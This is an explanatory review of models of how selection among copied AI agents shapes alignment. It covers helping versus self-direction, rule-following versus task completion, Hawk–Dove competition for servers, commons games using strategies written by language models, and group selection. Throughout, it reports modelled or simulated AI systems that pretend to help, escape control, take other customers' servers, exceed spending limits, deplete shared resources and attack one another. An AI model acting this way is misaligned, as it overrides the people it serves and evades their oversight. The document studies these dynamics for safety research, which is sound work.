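| 100% | 0.25 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0% |

The first row shows the highest rate of helping that selection favours. Even when people make no mistakes and the lineage depends on them completely, that rate is only 50%, because p/c is 0.05/0.10. If engineers made the infrastructure more reliable, so that shocks came in only 1% of cycles, the maximum would fall to 10%. In this model, then, protecting AI systems from breakdowns weakens selection for helping the people who repair them.

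Selection favours alignment only if people favour the copies that helped them. If aligned copies make everyone richer and people respond by restoring all AI systems more generously, self-directed rivals get the same benefit without making any sacrifice, and selection then favours no alignment at all.

People could also reward help directly in normal cycles. Selection favours full alignment, with or without shocks, if the extra reward an aligned copy can expect at least makes up for the growth it loses by helping. If people judge behaviour correctly 90% of the time and helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, a reward worth 12.5% of its normal growth would be enough. This looks more dependable than waiting for disasters, though it still requires people to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart.

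As in the scandal example, the result changes if all the copies must act alike. With perfect targeting and the same numbers as in the table, if the copies choose separately, the aligned share falls gradually as h rises and reaches zero at about 0.53. If they must all choose alike, the whole lineage helps until h reaches about 0.16, and above that none of it does. A small improvement in the AI's ability to repair itself could then switch selection from favouring complete alignment to favouring none.

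#### How the incentive could disappear

A lineage can become less dependent on people as the AI population grows, even if its technology stays the same. Suppose people have a fixed total capacity to restore AI systems, and a lineage can initially provide a tenth as much help per copy as people can (h = 0.1). With perfect targeting, selection favours an aligned share of about 40%. If the AI population doubles, people's help per copy halves, so h rises to 0.2 and the favoured share falls to 31%. The share is zero by the time the population is six times its original size.

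Lo and Zhao also consider penalties. Suppose people reduce the copying of any system they judge to be self-directed, and they judge wrongly 10% of the time. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15% and escaping people's control by 20%. Genuine helpers grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Avoiding a lighter penalty reduces growth more than the penalty itself would, while a heavier one slows misjudged helpers so much that pretending becomes the better strategy.

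These results describe the long-run outcome of selection, which may be a long way off. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people first favoured aligned systems and then stopped penalising or rewarding them in normal cycles. Depending on the case, the aligned share typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones, to get close to its long-run value. Measurements taken in the first few decades could therefore look reassuring even if the long-run share was too low.

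Nobody knows the real values of p, s or h. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of failures from which to estimate the chance of a shock. They tried 400,000 combinations of assumed values and compared the aligned share that selection favoured with the share needed for people to survive. The favoured share was high enough in 2.4% of combinations under their starting ranges, and in 99.7% after they made four of the ranges more favourable. They warn that neither figure is the probability of a real outcome. The model helps show which quantities matter, but it gives little basis for predicting how many AI systems will help people.

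### Finishing tasks and following rules

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies agents that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In its main example, the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. Only agents that took the rewarded action leave copies. An agent that always finishes the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage of such agents lasts only five generations on average. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80% of agents finish the task and 20% obey the rule, although its agents succeed only 68% of the time on average.

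A test that rewards only finished tasks selects for a different lineage, the one that always finishes them. That lineage disappears the first time its surroundings reward good conduct instead, so doing well in such a test is poor evidence that a lineage will last once people start using it.

The lineage that lasts may still break rules often, because its mix of behaviours reflects what people reward, which can differ from what they say they want. If customers usually reward agents that exceed a spending limit to finish on time, selection will favour a lineage in which most agents exceed it. Selection favours a lineage with no violations only in situations where people never reward them.

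Brennan and colleagues also compare ways to build the choice into an agent. One is to give it fixed weights for the task and the rule. If the task has any weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even where people would never approve of breaking it. Suppose agent 412 must not take another customer's servers. With fixed weights, it would become more likely to take them as its deadline became more important.

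Another way is to let the agent learn from how often people have rewarded each action in each situation. In the model, the agent gradually comes to match people's judgments, but later training can undo this. Suppose agent 412's lineage has met the server situation 100 times and people have rewarded restraint every time. A developer then trains it in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. After another 100 encounters, half of the copies would take the servers. But if someone checks one copy at each encounter, they will more likely than not see a violation by the 12th. If people had rewarded restraint 1,000 times instead of 100, the reversal would take 1,000 encounters, but a first violation would still be more likely than not by the 37th.

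The first violation comes sooner when there are more copies. Someone who checks four copies at each encounter instead of one typically needs about half as many encounters to see a violation. Forgetting also makes it easier to undo what the agent has learned. If each new experience moves the agent's probability a tenth of the way towards the action just rewarded, at most seven encounters reverse its habit, no matter how long it was trained before.

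A built-in prohibition avoids these problems because later experience can't change it, but this also means experience can't correct it if the designer was wrong to include it. Brennan and colleagues see a case for prohibitions where a single violation could end a whole deployment. A rule against taking other people's servers seems sensible, but a rule against every purchase above an estimated budget seems less so, since the estimate may be wrong.

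Brennan and colleagues support their mathematics with experiments on small neural networks, which suggest that memory and the choice of training target both matter. They acknowledge that the experiments don't show that deployed language models learn the same way. Neither they nor Lo and Zhao have field data on which deployed agents are copied by operators. Applying either model to real agents would require records of how often whole lineages lose copies together, and whether the agents that overreached lost more copies than the rest.

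## How do interactions between systems separate the two levels?

When agents compete for the same servers, customers and money, an agent's copying rate probably depends on how many of its rivals are acquisitive, because a strategy that helps an agent get copied while few agents use it may stop helping once many do. The forecasts of how acquisitive agents spread have so far assumed no such dependence.

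### When the environment consists of other agents

The 2021 theorems of Turner and colleagues describe one agent in an environment with fixed rules. If rivals always react in the same way, we can build their reactions into those rules, and the theorems still apply. But if customers replace half of the frugal rivals with acquisitive ones, the agent may lose a bid for a spare server that it would have won before. We would have to apply the theorems again to the new environment, and we can't use them to predict the mix of rivals.

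Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, redefines power for games with more than one player. A player's power is the best reward it could expect if everyone else kept to their current strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. One gets a point if the choices match, and the other if they differ. If both always choose heads, each has a power of 1, because the player who wants a match is already winning and the other could win by switching to tails. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than half a point whatever it does, so their combined power is 1 instead of 2.

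Stavrianos proves a general version of this for games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' combined power is at least that total, and equals it only when every player is responding as well as possible to the others. So as players stop making mistakes that others could exploit, power becomes scarcer. This result isn't enough to predict which strategies will become common, because that depends on how well each strategy does against the current mix and how the mix then changes.

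### Hawks and Doves

John Maynard Smith and George Price published the best-known model of this kind in 1973. According to *Introduction to Game Theory*, they wanted to know why male deer often settle disputes with ritual contests that rarely cause serious injury, when we might expect selection to favour the most dangerous fighters.

In the *Hawk–Dove game*, two animals compete for a prize worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove retreats from a Hawk and shares the prize with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain V or to lose C from injury.

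Let the prize for our agents be a block of server time worth 2, half of which is enough for either agent's task. An acquisitive agent plays Hawk by trying to take the whole block. A frugal agent plays Dove by taking half, and gives way if the other agent tries to take it all. If two acquisitive agents clash, one gets the block and the other loses work worth 4.

| Payoff to | Against an acquisitive agent | Against a frugal agent |
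|---|---|---|
| An acquisitive agent | −1 | 2 |
| A frugal agent | 0 | 1 |

The −1 is the average of gaining 2 and losing 4. If a fraction h of the agents are acquisitive and they meet at random, then:

Acquisitive agent's average payoff = −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h

Frugal agent's average payoff = 1 − h

| Acquisitive share | Acquisitive agent's payoff | Frugal agent's payoff | Average over all agents |
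|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A rare acquisitive agent nearly always meets frugal ones and gets twice their payoff, so acquisitive agents spread. As they spread, they meet each other more often, and their advantage disappears when they reach 50% of the population. Above 50%, frugal agents would do better and the acquisitive share would fall. Biologists call fitness *frequency-dependent* when it depends on how common each type is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the idea to R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. The rarer sex has more offspring on average, so selection favours parents who produce it.

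Suppose the number of copies an agent leaves is proportional to 4 plus its average payoff, where the 4 represents business it gets regardless of these disputes. If 100 of 1,000 agents are acquisitive at the start, their share reaches 28% after 10 cycles, 42% after 20 and 49% after 40. With fixed copying rates of 1.5 for acquisitive agents and 1 for the others, the acquisitive share also started at 10% but passed 50% in six cycles and kept growing.

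By the end, the average payoff has halved, from 1 when all the agents were frugal to 0.5. Both types now get 0.5, so selection has spread an acquisitive strategy that leaves every agent worse off, including those that use it. Power in Stavrianos's sense has fallen even further, since the best payoff an agent could get was 2 when its rivals were all frugal and is now 0.5.

The best choice for an individual also depends on the population's mix. An agent that cares only about its payoff should grab the whole block when 25% of its rivals are acquisitive, and give way when 75% are. At 50% it has no reason to prefer either, so we could know its goal perfectly and still be unable to predict what it will do, even though we can predict the mix exactly.

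In general, as long as the loss from a clash, C, exceeds the value of the prize, V, the acquisitive share settles at V/C and the average payoff at (V/2)(1 − V/C). If the loss were 20 instead of 4, only 10% of agents would end up acquisitive and the average payoff would be 0.9. If operators made clashes safer by cutting the loss to 2.5, the share would rise to 80% and the average payoff would fall to 0.2. Making clashes safer therefore helps any agent caught in one but can leave all agents worse off once the population has adjusted. If the loss fell below 2, acquisitive agents would do better whatever the others did, and frugal agents would disappear.

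*Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* checked the V/C rule in simulated populations with a prize of 6. With a cost of 12, Hawks settled at half the population, as predicted. When the predicted share of Hawks was above 90%, chance events eliminated the Doves, and the remaining Hawks then died out because they lost more than they gained in the average fight.

### The same 50% from different agents

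A population in which half of the actions are grabs could contain 500 agents that always grab and 500 that never do, or 1,000 identical agents that each grab half of the time. The average payoff is 0.5 in both cases, and the average number of clashes is also the same. Either arrangement can persist here, but if a shared scandal could wipe out every acquisitive agent at once, only a lineage whose agents mixed their behaviour could keep both kinds of action going.

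Identical mixers can resist newcomers because grabbing half of the time is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning that once everyone uses it, selection will remove any rare alternative. Agents that always grab and agents that never grab both average 0.5 against mixers, the same as mixers get against each other, so neither has a disadvantage at first. But when two agents that always grab meet, they get −1 each, while a mixer averages −0.5 against one of them. Two agents that never grab get 1 each, while a mixer averages 1.5 against one of them. Both kinds of newcomer therefore do worse than the mixers once they are common enough to meet their own kind.

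Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, point out that the Hawk–Dove model predicts only the population's overall mixture of strategies. In their simulations of finite populations, individuals who all mixed strategies in the same way were generally much less likely to take over than earlier work had reported. The likelihood depended on population size, the kind of competition and the initial strategies. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, likewise found that selection distinguishes only in subtle ways between a population of such mixers and one whose members each play a single strategy. So if a market has settled at a 50% mixture, the theory isn't enough to infer how a particular agent behaves.

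Watching agent 412 in ten disputes would settle the question. An agent that always grabs will do so in all ten, while a mixer has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing the same. The answer affects whether an operator should retire every agent that grabbed in its last dispute. If there are two fixed types, this removes all the acquisitive agents, although a single new one could start the spread again. If all the agents are mixers, it removes half of them without changing the rate of grabbing, because the rest will still grab half the time.

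### Overusing a shared resource

A *tragedy of the commons* occurs when each user of a shared resource gains by taking more, while everyone bears the damage. AI systems have already caused small ones. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions one in which programs collecting training data for language models competed to download from small code-hosting sites and sent so many requests that some of the sites went down.

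One game that Willis and colleagues study shows why group size matters. A group shares a stock of 100 units. In each round, a greedy player takes an equal share of the stock and a restrained player takes half that. What remains then regrows, and if everyone is restrained, it always returns to 100. If everyone is greedy, they empty the stock in the first round and it never recovers.

When one player in a group of 4 is greedy in every round and the others stay restrained, the greedy player collects about 288 units over 20 rounds. That is 15% more than the 250 it would have collected by being restrained. In a group of 64, greed increases the player's total by about 97%, because one player among 64 barely reduces the stock. In both groups the greedy player collects twice as much as each of the others, but in the group of 4 it also cuts each other player's total from 250 to 144.

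#### 512 users choosing assistants

Willis and colleagues asked three language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for this game and two others. In the *public goods* game, everyone in the group receives an equal share of double the total contributions. In the *collective risk* game, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. The researchers asked for either a Collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic", or a Selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". Each model described its strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all.

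They then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by a model and an attitude. In each generation, the assistants played four games of 20 rounds in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if the payoffs were equal and at most 73% if the other user had done much better. Occasional random changes kept every combination of model and attitude available. The table averages the last 100 of 2,000 generations over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% for the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% for the highest.

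| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, Selfish assistants took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. Welfare in the collective risk game was 23%, close to the roughly 24% the group would score if nobody ever contributed. Letting each assistant play 16 games per generation instead of four made little difference.

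Selection caused the fall in the Collective share. If payoffs had not affected copying, the two attitudes would have been equally common on average, so a Collective share of 9% to 19% is strong evidence of selection against Collective assistants in large groups. The 56% share in the shared-stock game is much weaker evidence that selection favoured them in small groups.

A population's welfare at a given mix of Collective and Selfish assistants depended on the models' strategies, which were fixed before the simulation began. Users could copy a model and an attitude, but they couldn't change the programs. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only 50% welfare in the shared-stock game even when every player was Collective, while Claude's and GPT's did well. In groups of 4, Gemini's strategies preserved the stock even when every player was Selfish. When Willis and colleagues made users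 four times as sensitive to differences in payoff, the Collective share in that game fell from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. By then, 87% of users had Selfish Gemini assistants. Someone who tracked only the share of Selfish assistants would have predicted a decline in welfare.

Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risks, not a forecast for deployed assistants. Real users may stay with a familiar brand or avoid the effort or expense of switching. The assistants in the simulation also could not communicate or recognise one another. A market with reputations or enforceable limits might support more restraint.

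### When competition between groups favours restraint

Frugal agents can become more common overall even if they leave fewer copies than acquisitive agents in every data centre. Suppose two data centres each host 100 agents, and in both an acquisitive agent leaves 0.2 more copies than a frugal one. All agents leave more copies in the centre where most are frugal, because its shared machines are rarely overloaded. If this difference between the centres is large enough, frugal agents leave more copies on average across the two.

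| | Copies of frugal agents | Copies of acquisitive agents | Frugal share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly frugal centre | 80 × 1.8 = 144 | 20 × 2.0 = 40 | 80%, then 78% |
| Mostly acquisitive centre | 20 × 0.6 = 12 | 80 × 0.8 = 64 | 20%, then 16% |
| Both centres | 156 | 104 | 50%, then 60% |

The frugal share falls in each centre but rises overall. This is *group selection*, in which a trait spreads because groups that have more of it grow faster or attract more imitators. The Price equation splits the rise of 0.10 into +0.125 from the difference between the centres and −0.025 from competition within them. An engineer who compared agents within either centre would correctly find that acquisitive agents leave more copies, but would be wrong to predict that they will become more common overall in the next cycle.

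The rise can't last if the centres stay separate, because nearly all the agents will eventually be in the centre that began mostly frugal, where the frugal share falls in every cycle. For frugality to last, something has to keep recreating the differences between centres, for example by replacing the agents in failing centres with copies of agents from successful ones.

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why many Collective users survived in groups of 4 in two of the games. Small random groups differ more from one another than large ones do. If half of all users are Collective, a Collective user in a group of 4 has a one in eight chance that the other three are too, but a group of 64 would almost never be all Collective. Group selection can't be the whole explanation for the public goods game, because a player in a group of 4 who contributes 1 unit gets back only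 half a unit of it, whatever the others contribute. Always contributing would therefore still lose on average in randomly formed groups. The survivors probably also benefited because many Collective programs contributed only when enough others had done so in the previous round.

#### Ways of using AI

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of how people use AI, not of the policies of AI systems. People can use AI as a *complement*, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, or as a *substitute*, letting it produce most of the work. In the model, stronger group boundaries change which of these strategies wins.

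In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in their group. Most fall short, but a few surpass that person, and the next generation learns from them. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI makes learners' results better on average but also more alike, and that substitution does both more strongly. If α is the typical shortfall, β measures how much results vary and N is the number of people in the group, then its skill grows in each generation by approximately:

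Growth = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The table uses one of the paper's illustrative settings for a group of 1,000, with α = 1 and β = 0.5 for people who don't use AI. Complementary use reduces α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitution halves both.

| Everyone's way of using AI | A learner's average result, relative to the person they learn from | Group's growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.71 | 2.74 |
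| Complement | −0.53 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | −0.36 | 1.37 |

People in the model tend to imitate the AI habits of those with more skill. Substitution gives each learner the best average result but halves the group's growth, because few people surpass the best of the last generation. When anyone could imitate anyone, substitution became the dominant habit.

Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups. One began with no AI users, one with 10% complementary users and one with 10% substitute users. In a run where 85% of encounters were reserved for members of the same group, complementary use eventually spread through all three. This separation gave the complementary group time to build its lead before substitute use could spread into it. In a larger set of runs, complementary use won only when more than about 90% of learning took place inside the group.

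This result follows from the model's assumptions about error and variation, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support. No language model took part, so language models' habits can't explain the result. To apply the idea to acquisitive agents, we would need evidence that restrained groups do better and that others copy them for that reason. Even then, competition between groups might favour agents that share within their own group and take from everyone else.

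### Competing to survive or to reproduce

Interactions can also change how agents behave without changing how common each type of agent is. Anthropic warns that a group of AI agents can act in misaligned ways even if each agent has had alignment training. An effect like this may explain a result in Pasichnyk's *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026).

Pasichnyk placed 16 agents on a 9-by-9 grid with sources of food and tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose every agent's actions, which included gathering, trading and attacking. Each agent used up food every turn and died if it ran out. In two 60-turn games where each agent used food at a low rate of 2 per turn, the agents made 76 and 85 attacks, and only three or four of them survived.

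In another version with the same food cost, agents could also send messages and reproduce. Eight could propose reproduction, and the other eight could accept or refuse. Over 40 turns, the agents tried to reproduce 17 times, produced three offspring and made no attacks. Twelve agents were alive at the end.

Selection probably does not explain the absence of attacks. Offspring inherited attributes such as strength and speed from their parents, but the same unchanged model made every agent's decisions, so agents could not spread a peaceful policy by having more offspring. Claude probably responded differently to a prompt that offered reproduction and conversation. Pasichnyk also attributes the agents' behaviour to what the model learned before the experiment.

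Even the effect of the new rules is uncertain. Pasichnyk ran the reproductive version only once, on a smaller grid and with a different version of the software. The number of attacks also ranged from 10 to 85 among survival games with the same food cost and the same number of food and token sources.

The number of attacks is also a poor measure of how aggressive each agent was. When Pasichnyk raised the food cost from 2 to 7, attacks fell from at least 76 to 19, mostly because the agents died sooner and the game ended after 20 turns. Attacks made up 11.7% of actions in one of the low-cost games and 9.5% in the high-cost game, so the surviving agents were nearly as aggressive as before.

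To test whether competition to reproduce selects for peaceful agents, researchers would have to give agents different instructions about fighting, let offspring inherit them, and track the population for many generations. They would also need a comparison in which parents were chosen at random, like the neutral condition in the simulated arithmetic market. If attacks also disappeared in that comparison, the cause would be the model's response to the game, not selection.
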